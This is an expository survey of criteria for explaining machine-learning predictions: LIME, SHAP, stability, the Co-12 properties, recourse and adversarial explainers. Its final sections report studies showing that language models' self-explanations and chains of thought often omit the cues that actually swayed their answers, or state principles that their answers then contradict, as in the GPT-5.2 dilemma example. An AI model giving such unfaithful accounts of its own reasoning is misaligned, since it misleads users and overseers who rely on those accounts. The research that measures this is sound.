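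To measure the trade-off itself, researchers would have to explain the same classifier at several levels of detail, then test how faithful each explanation was and how well people could use it. They would also need to include reviews the classifier got wrong. ChatGPT classified every review in this study correctly, so the results don't show whether a readable explanation of a wrong answer would have convinced people just as much.

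## Requirements added to the two or proposed in their place

Researchers have proposed many other requirements since the LIME paper, often because a method failed in a way that the original two did not clearly describe. Some spell out part of faithfulness or intelligibility. Others conflict with one of the two, or concern something outside the explanation, such as the motives of the person who provides it.

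### SHAP and its axioms

LIME's weights depend on settings such as the kernel width, which users have no principled way to choose. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) tried to replace such choices with axioms, which are properties that any good list of scores should have. Their method is called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction in the same form:

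g(*z*′) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*′₁ + … + φ_M*z*′_M.

Here *z*′ is LIME's row of ones and zeros, *M* is the number of features, φ₀ is a starting value and φ_i is the score of feature *i*. Lundberg and Lee wanted the scores to have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output for the case being explained.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case scores zero.
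- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

LIME's proximity-weighted explanation of "not bad" lacks local accuracy because its values add up to 0.72 (0.10 + 0.46 + 0.16), while the model's output is 0.8. The Saabas method, an earlier method for tree-based models, had local accuracy and missingness but not consistency, according to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). It could therefore give a feature a lower score even though the feature had become more important to the model.

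Lundberg and Lee state that only one set of scores has all three properties. These are the Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (*M* − |S| − 1)! / *M*!] × [f(S with *i*) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other features and |S| is the number of features in it. The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that feature *i* makes. "Not bad" has only two orders, and the starting value is the model's output for the empty text, 0.5.

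| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| "bad" first | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0 |

The scores add up correctly, but a reader can't tell from the 0 for "bad" whether the word has no effect on the model's output or whether deleting it would halve the probability. A model that outputs 0.8 for any text containing "not" and 0.5 for any other text would have the same Shapley values for "not bad", 0.3 and 0, even though "bad" never affects its output.

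The uniqueness claim also needs symmetry, the condition that features with the same role in the model get the same score. Without it, a method could add the words in reading order only, which gives −0.1 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". These scores also add up to 0.3, and absent words score zero. Consistency holds because each score is a single contribution and can't fall when that contribution rises. This method has all three properties but doesn't produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee built on a 1985 theorem that includes a symmetry condition and argued that it was redundant in their setting, but the reading-order method is a counterexample. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also finds gaps in their argument, including sets they did not define and a claim they did not prove.

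Symmetry is a reasonable rule for dividing a prize among players, but it is less clear why an explanation of how a model processes a review should satisfy it, since word order may matter.

#### What SHAP changes in LIME's formula

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's own formula produces Shapley values if Ω is zero and the proximity weights are

π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, |*z*′|) × |*z*′| × (*M* − |*z*′|)],

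where |*z*′| is the number of features present and C(*M*, |*z*′|) is the number of ways to choose that many. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both.

This makes the SHAP surrogate less accurate elsewhere. For "not bad", it predicts 0.8 for "not" alone and 0.5 for "bad" alone, each 0.4 too high. LIME's proximity-weighted surrogate is off by 0.16 on each. On LIME's weighted loss, the SHAP surrogate scores 0.16 and LIME's scores 0.064.

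The new weights also no longer define a neighbourhood around the original text, as LIME's do. In a review of ten distinct words, a version with one word left counts as much as a version with one word deleted, and 70 times as much as a version with five deleted. Because Ω is zero, nothing limits the length of the list, so a review with 50 distinct words can get 50 scores.

Another difficulty is defining what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define it as not knowing the feature's value, so they average the model's output over cases that share the known features. In the hypothetical town where income and postcode always go together, suppose half the applicants live in the north and a model approves exactly those. Anyone who knows an applicant has a high income can infer that she lives in the north and will be approved. By this definition, her income and postcode each get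 a score of 0.25, although the model ignores income. Lundberg and Lee usually approximate the average by treating the features as independent, which gives postcode 0.5 and income 0, so in this case the approximation is more faithful to the model than the definition is.

Local accuracy and consistency are limited demands for faithfulness. Local accuracy requires the scores to add up to the right total for one case, and consistency requires them to move in the right direction when the model changes. Neither shows that one number per feature can describe the model. None of the axioms concerns whether a reader can understand the explanation, and there is no longer a cap on the number of features listed, which LIME used to keep its lists readable.

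### Stability

LIME samples at random, so it can give different explanations of the same prediction. For the text "not bad", three versions of the text are enough to fit a linear model exactly, and the result depends on which three LIME draws.

| Versions drawn | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad", "not", "bad" | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "not bad", "not", empty text | −0.1 | 0.4 |
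| "not bad", "bad", empty text | 0.7 | −0.4 |

Thousands of samples would prevent this for a two-word text. But a review with 50 distinct words has more than a quadrillion versions, and LIME draws 5,000 samples by default.

Faithfulness already rules out this kind of instability, since two conflicting reports about the same model and case can't both be right. Taking more samples will make the results of different runs more similar, but the weights may still be misleading.

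Researchers also use "stability" to mean that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this for a case *x* by searching its neighbourhood for the largest value of

‖e(*x*) − e(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where e(*x*) is the list of scores for *x*, *x*′ is a nearby input and the double bars measure distance. A low value means that the explanation changes slowly.

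In one experiment, a network classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy with a probability of 0.7307, but the gradient-based heat maps for the two were very different. Adding noise to a handwritten digit changed LIME's explanation greatly but hardly changed the network's output. LIME and SHAP were both stable on a simple linear classifier but not on a neural network. In general, methods that work by altering the input were less stable than those based on gradients.

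Some of LIME's poor results may come from its random sampling, which this measure doesn't distinguish from real sensitivity to the input. Even a small random difference between two explanations produces a large ratio when the inputs are very close.

#### When the model itself jumps

In the lending model with the guarantor rule, a faithful explanation can change completely between two nearly identical applicants. Suppose both have guarantors, but one earns just over the £40,000 threshold and the other just under it. The explanation gives income a score of 1 and the guarantor 0 for the first applicant, and the reverse for the second. With income measured in thousands of pounds, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in income is about 7 if their incomes differ by £200 and about 700 if they differ by £2, and it has no upper limit. A method that answered "income" for everybody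 would get a perfect score of 0 and be wrong about every applicant whom the model approved because of a guarantor.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer debugging a model probably wants an exact trace from output to input, including any erratic behaviour. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the thing it predicts needs an explanation limited to the features the model uses consistently. They think such an explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

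The advice for the second purpose gives up some faithfulness, which disadvantages people near a jump. For example, a smoothed explanation would hide the threshold from an applicant who earns £39,900 and has especially strong reason to know about it.

The same researchers also tried to avoid the conflict by changing the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, ask for explicitness (their word for intelligibility), faithfulness and stability, and build networks of the form

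f(*x*) = θ₁(*x*)h₁(*x*) + … + θ_k(*x*)h_k(*x*).

Each h measures how strongly a concept, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, is present. The corresponding θ is that concept's weight, which can vary from one input to another.

This form guarantees nothing by itself, because θ could vary wildly. If income is the only feature, for example, any model's output can be written as income multiplied by (output ÷ income), which satisfies local accuracy but explains nothing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise the network during training when θ differs from the rates at which the output changes with each feature. Near any given case, the network then behaves much like a linear model with weights θ. Because the model is stable, a faithful explanation of it will be stable too. The developer chooses how much accuracy to risk for this stability. The method works only during training,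 so it can't explain a model that already exists.

### Twelve properties beginning with "Co"

Nauta and colleagues found that, among papers introducing a new explanation method, many supported it only with examples that looked right, and only one in five tested it on users. To encourage broader evaluation, they grouped the qualities that earlier writers had asked of explanations into twelve properties, called the Co-12. The last column of the table compares each property with faithfulness and human intelligibility.

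| Group | Property | What it asks | Relation to the original two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Is the explanation true of the model? | Faithfulness |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Faithfulness |
| Content | Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Mostly follows from faithfulness |
| Content | Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Can conflict with faithfulness |
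| Content | Contrastivity | Does it show why this output and not another? | Depends on the reader's question |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Does it use concepts that people understand? | Intelligibility |
| Presentation | Compactness | Is it short? | Intelligibility |
| Presentation | Composition | Is its format clear? | Intelligibility |
| Presentation | Confidence | Does it say how certain the model or the explanation is? | Extra information |
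| User | Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? | Intelligibility |
| User | Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? | Plausibility, which can conflict with faithfulness |
| User | Controllability | Can the user interact with it? | Helps intelligibility |

The most useful addition divides faithfulness into correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). An explanation that names one real cause out of ten is correct but very incomplete, while one that lists all ten but gets the direction of one effect wrong is more complete but incorrect. A single faithfulness score could measure either property.

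Consistency also requires a method that sees only inputs and outputs to give the same explanation for two models whose outputs match on every input. This requirement is more doubtful because, as the two multiplying programs showed, it is reasonable only if the explanation describes the models' behaviour and not the process behind it.

As a checklist, the Co-12 can show which claims about a method still lack evidence. For example, a paper that shows only that its explanations are short has tested compactness and none of the other properties. Nauta and colleagues say that completeness should be balanced against compactness and correctness, and they want researchers to report a separate measure for each property. But the list does not rank the properties, even though failing on correctness is much more serious than failing on confidence or controllability. An explanation that had every property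 except correctness would be a clear, short and believable account of something the model doesn't do.

### Explanatory virtues

Two research teams explained how the same kind of network performs the same task, and their explanations both seemed sound but described incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that researchers need grounds for preferring one explanation to another. They take these grounds from the philosophy of science, where writers have long debated which qualities make a theory more likely to be true, known as explanatory virtues.

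Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require an explanation to be valid. It must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a step-by-step chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. They then use the virtues, three of which they consider most important, to choose among valid explanations.

Simplicity has several possible measures, such as the number of things an explanation mentions or the length of its description. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data collected after someone proposed it, and it includes usefulness for later tasks. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve

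log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data already collected. The explanation "the lender approves everyone who earns over £40,000, except these three people" is easy to vary. Whenever it fails, its defender can add another exception, which improves the fit but makes the explanation longer.

This score has the same structure as LIME's formula but limits complexity for a different reason. Ribeiro and colleagues did so because people can absorb only a limited amount of information, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity as a sign of truth. If a reader found a short explanation hard to follow, that would count against the explanation for LIME but not for Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

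The virtues are therefore evidence of faithfulness, in particular of whether an explanation's steps match the network's, and not an alternative to it. This evidence is fallible. For a program that multiplies, "it adds repeatedly" is about as simple an explanation as "it looks up the answer in a table", and both predict every product correctly, so neither simplicity nor fruitfulness can distinguish the true explanation from the false one. The requirement that an explanation refer to real things inside the program does distinguish them, but it is itself a requirement of faithfulness.

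It is also uncertain how far simplicity indicates that an explanation of a neural network is true. A trained network only has to produce good outputs, and nothing obvious forces it to use the mechanism that is shortest to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that researchers have yet to agree on a suitable measure of simplicity. They assessed four kinds of method and found that researchers often neglected simplicity, general laws, and explanations that cover many phenomena at once.

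### Usefulness

Pinto and Paquette, who study educational software, argue that every explanation should aim to be useful, and that what is useful depends on the person. A teacher may want to know why a student is struggling, while a researcher may want to find a fault in the model. Their field had paid little attention to whether explanations met these needs. They cite a review of explainable models of student performance that found no study that evaluated its explanations.

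Pinto and Paquette keep both original requirements, arguing that an explanation is useful only if its faithfulness and intelligibility each exceed some minimum. They treat plausibility as a precondition of intelligibility.

The claim about plausibility is hard to accept. One of their own examples is the explanation that a model considers a student disengaged because she did well on a problem. They call this nonsensical, but anyone can understand it. They also say that a faithful explanation of this kind is evidence of a fault in the model, and a reader has to understand the explanation to notice the fault.

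They also say too quickly that every useful explanation is faithful. The imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong would help people decide which answers to accept, even though its highlights give no information about the model's reasons. An explanation must be faithful when the task depends on those reasons, as it does when a developer wants to repair the model.

The usual tests of understanding also don't guarantee usefulness. Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire about a network that detects students who exploit learning software to get answers without learning. Participants see a grid of five student actions, each described by 24 yes-or-no features, and the patterns that the network looks for. They say whether the network would flag the student. Pinto and Paquette point out that someone could do well by comparing the coloured squares, without knowing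 what the network is for. A teacher who could do only that would predict the network's decisions perfectly but still not know how to help the student.

Usefulness is a good reason to test explanations on real tasks, but it can't replace faithfulness and intelligibility as requirements. Showing that an explanation helped with one task doesn't show why it helped, and without knowing why, nobody can tell whether it will help with the next.

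### Recourse for the person affected

Someone refused a loan may care less about how the model works than about how to get a different answer next time. Researchers call the ability to change the outcome recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explanations designed for people in this position. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000.

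Wachter and colleagues read European data-protection law as containing no binding right to an explanation. Companies also wanted to protect their trade secrets, and few laypeople could use a description of millions of internal variables. Wachter and colleagues therefore set out three aims: to help the person understand the decision, to give her grounds for contesting it, and to show her what she could change to get the result she wants. They say that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

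A counterfactual explanation in their sense states which values led to the score and which other values would have changed it, with everything else the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. They often prefer to offer several alternatives, because the smallest change may be one that the person can't make. For example, the lending model with the £40,000 threshold might refuse someone who earns £39,900 and has no guarantor. The model would have accepted her if she had earned £100 more or had a guarantor, and only she knows which would be easier.

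Faithfulness is still required. The lender must be right that the model would approve her at £40,000, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it again. The statement is faithful about two inputs but doesn't describe the rest of the model. It is also highly intelligible, so it meets both of the original requirements for a narrow question.

Recourse adds conditions that neither faithfulness nor intelligibility covers, and they concern the applicant and the lender more than the explanation. The applicant must be able to make the change that the explanation describes. If she raises her income by changing jobs, she will have spent less time with her employer, and the model may count that against her. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering such changes together, for example income with career. The lender must also still be using the same model when she applies again, so Wachter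 and colleagues limit their promise to the current model.

Contesting a decision is the hardest of their three aims to achieve this way. The applicant can't tell from a true statement about income whether the model would also have approved her at her present income if she lived in another postcode. If the model discriminates, she could follow the advice, get the loan and never learn of the discrimination.

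### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where the people who give and receive an explanation have opposing interests. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer wants to give the doctors who use it the most helpful explanations possible. A bank that has refused a loan has no such motive if the applicant might use the explanation to show discrimination.

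Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings. Several explanations of the same decision are usually possible, so providers can choose one that suits their own interests without anyone noticing. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that people can make attribution methods give wrong results about what a model relies on.

Bordt and colleagues say that an outside examiner can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. If she has enough access to test the explanation properly, they think she would do better to test the model's decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave any discretion to the owner of a black box should forbid black boxes and require models that are inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained.

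Their survey of European law shows how vague the requirement of intelligibility can be. The draft AI Act at the time required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret the output. "Users" meant the organisations that deploy a system, so an explanation of a loan decision had to be intelligible to the bank.

Faithfulness and intelligibility still hold as standards in an adversarial setting. If the bank misreports the reasons for the model's decision, its explanation wrongs the applicant because it is unfaithful, but she can't find that out. An adversarial setting therefore adds a procedural requirement that someone independent of the provider be able to check the explanation.

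Direct testing does not make explanations redundant either. An examiner who changes only the postcode on 1,000 refused applications and finds that the model now approves 300 has learned something important about the model. To tell an applicant or a court, she has to put it into words that are both true and understandable.

### Explanations of scientific models

Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics now train models on their data and explain the models, hoping to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to support conclusions about the world. Scientists establish reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison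 shows whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

Oh and Jin describe networks that learned to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The heat maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the explanation was faithful. But the markers have nothing to do with disease. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

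A fault like this is harder to find if the misleading feature is present in all the available data. Suppose staff in every available hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on the patient's position will make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of the disease, and more data of the same kind will not tell them apart. Someone would have to edit the images or find a hospital that positions every patient the same way, which would require some knowledge of the disease or the hospitals.

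Finally, Oh and Jin consider a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Its internal structure could still differ from the phenomenon's, as the two multiplying programs show. If the phenomenon works by addition and the model looks up its answers, a perfectly faithful explanation of the model is a false account of the phenomenon.

This is convincing about mechanisms but less so about what would happen if some input changed, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a model were right about every input, including those an experimenter would have to create, a true statement about which changes would alter its output would also be true of the phenomenon. But scientists could hardly know that a model was so accurate without doing the experiments, and Oh and Jin's main point is that such evidence has to come from outside the model.

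They also consider the reply that scientists could build known causes into the model. A faithful explanation would then be correct about those causes, but only because the scientists had put them there. They do allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, if scientists have some outside reason to take it seriously and can test it.

Their argument limits what people may conclude from a faithful explanation, but it doesn't make faithfulness less valuable. The heat maps were useful because they correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers. Likewise, if LIME lists sneezing as evidence of flu, the doctor learns that the model associates the two. To find out whether sneezing is a good sign of flu, she has to study patients.

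## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

The methods described so far try to turn a model's outputs or calculations into something people can read. A language model, by contrast, can give a fluent explanation of its answer to anyone who asks. It is harder to tell whether that explanation has anything to do with how the model reached the answer.

These self-explanations resemble human ones, probably because the models learned from human writing. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three people examine GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions, and at least two of them found an explanation in 137 responses. By the same standard, 79 of these explanations named selected contributing factors, 86 used illustrations such as examples, and none was misleading. But because the raters saw only the text, they could notice an explanation that argued for a wrong answer but not one that misreported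 how GPT-4 had reached a right one.

Self-explanations can be written after the answer or before it. An after-the-fact explanation can't have influenced the answer, because language models write text in order, with each piece depending on the text before it. Chain-of-thought reasoning is written before the answer, and the model uses it to produce the answer, so it can affect the result. However, this reasoning can leave out what determined the answer, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

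### Cues that go unmentioned

Researchers can check a self-explanation against a known cause by adding a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and running the model with and without it. If the model answers B only when the cue is there, a faithful explanation has to mention the cue.

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2023. They put biasing cues in prompts. According to Kunz and Kuhlmann, the cues affected the models' answers but never appeared in the explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and stated their result in the paper's title, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

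Hase and Potts (2026) tested one such model, gpt-oss-120b, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. One set of six cues changed its answers to 35% of the questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a second language model read the reasoning and predicted what gpt-oss-120b would have answered without the cue. In tests before any special training, the second model detected the cue's influence in only 12% of the cases where the cue had changed the answer.

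After-the-fact explanations did no better in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). One test used posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added the user's opinion as a cue. When the opinion changed the verdict, two Qwen models (with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters) cited it in 1% and 0% of their explanations. With cues on exam questions, the rates were 9% and 38%.

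Similar omissions occur without planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked the 8-billion-parameter model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the stated reason was that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show was equally famous in both cases, so the stated reason omitted its position in the list, which mattered most to the choice.

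Cue tests are convincing because the researchers know what changed the answer, but each test covers only the cue they thought of. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that such tests depend on models being swayed by cues, a weakness that disappears as models improve. If a model ignores the professor's opinion, the test has nothing to measure. Some models, such as gpt-oss-120b, are still swayed, but this limitation is a good reason to want a test that also works on ordinary questions.

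### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that people who have read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. The test has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a similar case, for instance a patient who differs only in age.
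3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and guesses what the first model will say about the similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the question about the similar case, and the researchers check the guesses.

They then compute the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

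Suppose the predictor is right about 70 of 100 cases without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. An improvement from 90 to 99 is also nine points, but the gain is 0.9. The gain measures only the net change. In the first example, explanations might have corrected 12 wrong guesses and made three right ones wrong.

Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employee turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases. Five language models served as predictors.

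Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). The conclusion was the same when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more informative explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

A gain of 100% isn't always possible, because a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. For two models, the researchers estimated the ceiling, which is the gain a predictor would achieve if it always knew the model's most likely answer. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6% and a ceiling of 77.8%, so its explanations provided a little under half of the possible gain. Gemma 3 27B had a gain of 34.9% and a ceiling of 91.0%.

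The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, it was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

#### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the commercial models in their table.

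Researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader of this explanation would expect the model to continue straight whichever group was in the car's path. But when they swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

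In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but differences in sex, race or age hardly affected the rate. Overall, the results mostly don't fit the hidden gender bias that the example suggests. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features. The moral dilemmas were a partial exception, because differences in social values slightly raised the rate there.

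### The parallel with LIME

Mayne and colleagues compare their test with LIME. In their test, the explanation and the language model that reads it together correspond to LIME's surrogate. The neighbourhood consists of cases that differ from the original in at most two features, and wrong predictions serve as the loss.

Both methods therefore treat an explanation as good if it predicts the model's outputs on nearby inputs. LIME searches for the linear model with the smallest loss, whereas the test of self-explanations only scores the explanation the language model wrote, without searching for a better one.

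Explanations in words have the advantage that they can describe an interaction. Suppose a language model rates the review "not bad" as positive and explains that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad". A reader will correctly expect "bad" alone to be negative. LIME's two-word list, in which both words count in favour, could suggest that "bad" alone is positive. But the model's explanation doesn't mention that the model in the example also classifies "not" alone as negative, so, like LIME's list, it covers only part of the neighbourhood.

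LIME creates its nearby cases by altering inputs, and some of them may be unrealistic. Mayne and colleagues instead take real entries from each dataset, because artificial edits can produce patients whose medical details contradict each other. Their result depends on the choice of neighbourhood, as LIME's depends on kernel width, though their main conclusion held when they changed the maximum number of differing features.

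### Whether prediction is enough

A false explanation can still lead to accurate predictions, and real data make this problem worse in one respect. In the hypothetical town where all the high earners, and only they, live in the north, suppose a language model approves loans by postcode but says that it goes by income. Any two applicants who differ in one of these features differ in both, which the limit of two differing features still allows. Someone who predicts the model's decisions from its explanation will therefore be right every time, and the false explanation will score as well as the true one. Showing that it is false would require inventing a high earner in the south, the kind of unrealistic case that Mayne and colleagues avoid.

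Their own comparison of self-explanations with outside explanations raises a similar doubt. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain in each case, averaged over the top three models in each family.

| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanation | Explanation from another family |
|---|---|---|
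| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The self-explanations were better in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, meaning information an outsider can't get. Some of the advantage could come from a model's own chain of thought, but the Gemma models had an advantage without writing one.

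Explanations written by other models delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain that self-explanations did. Those other models had no access to the model being predicted and gave their own reasons for the same answer. Most of the gain therefore comes from reasons that a different model would also have given. Those reasons may be true of both models, since models trained on similar text may judge patients in similar ways, but the test can't show that a self-explanation reports anything inside the model.

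The remaining few points don't require self-knowledge either. A model that weights overtime heavily when predicting who will leave a job may also tend to mention overtime whenever it writes about the subject. Its explanations would then fit its later answers better than an outsider's would, even if it never inspected how it reached its first answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged knowledge differently and found none. They trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each on about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, on as many examples of the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after identical training. An earlier study with the same two models did find an advantage in tests with planted cues,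 so the question is still open.

A true explanation can have a low gain. If a model diagnoses heart disease from chest pain, as the predictor already assumed, a true explanation tells the predictor nothing new and its gain is zero. An explanation can also be true of one case without helping to predict the next, like the lender's statement that an applicant's income is above the threshold. The gain measures how much new, correct information an explanation gives a particular reader about the model's behaviour in similar cases. It is closer to a measure of fidelity than of faithfulness, if faithfulness means matching the model's process.

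### Unexpected behaviour on open-ended prompts

Karvonen and colleagues got a much less encouraging result in August 2026, when they studied behaviour that users would be more likely to ask about. Their procedure, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Another language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused it.

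In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to describe a piece of code that multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down and adds a number called "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the code returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. The names suggest a range that the code doesn't produce, and when the investigating model changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

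To test self-explanations, the researchers asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did. Five other language models then saw the conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming the two numbers, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the rate of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the rate moved by 15 or less. The self-explanations did not help any of the five predictors beyond what the conversation already provided.

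Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because one study used classification from structured records and the other used unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. This is plausible. A patient record has a short list of named features, so the predictor can learn a good deal about which changes will matter from an explanation that mentions three of them. In a long conversation, almost anything could cause the behaviour, including the name of a variable.

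Several other differences could also matter:

- The predictors in the open-ended study saw the model's whole response, which often contains some of its reasons. Those in the other study saw only an answer, so an explanation had more to add.
- The open-ended study selected behaviour because it was unexpected. Explanations that sound sensible will do worse on such cases than on ordinary ones.
- The predictors answered different questions. In one study they guessed a model's next answer, and in the other they judged whether an edit would change how often it did something.

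The model family can't be the whole reason for the difference between the studies' results, since Qwen models were among those whose explanations helped in the first study. A lack of room for improvement is also an unlikely reason for the null result. When one strong predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, judged edits for the smaller Qwen model from the conversation alone, it gave an edit that mattered a higher probability than one that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

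The selection of unexpected behaviour may be the most important difference, because it fits what Mayne and colleagues found with outside explanations. If most of the gain comes from reasons that any capable model would offer, self-explanations should help only when a model behaves for ordinary reasons. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could do so by separately scoring the cases in the first study's records where a model's answer was surprising.

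Self-explanations may be least informative when people most need them. A doctor usually asks a model to explain a diagnosis when it seems wrong, and rarely when it is an obvious one, such as flu in a patient with a fever and aching joints.

### Which explanations help, and whom they help

Both studies used language models as the predictors, so neither tested whether people can use the explanations. Hong and Roth had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of general-knowledge questions. After they read GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

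This trade-off is bad for anyone who has to decide when to rely on a model. Participants' comments show how it can happen. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the reader could apply directly to the new question.

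Language models gained much more from the same kind of explanation. In Hong and Roth's tests, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could decline to make a prediction, so part of the gain may come from declining less often. On the questions that people also answered, the main judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both guessed at random. Results from language models are therefore weak evidence of what human readers will understand.

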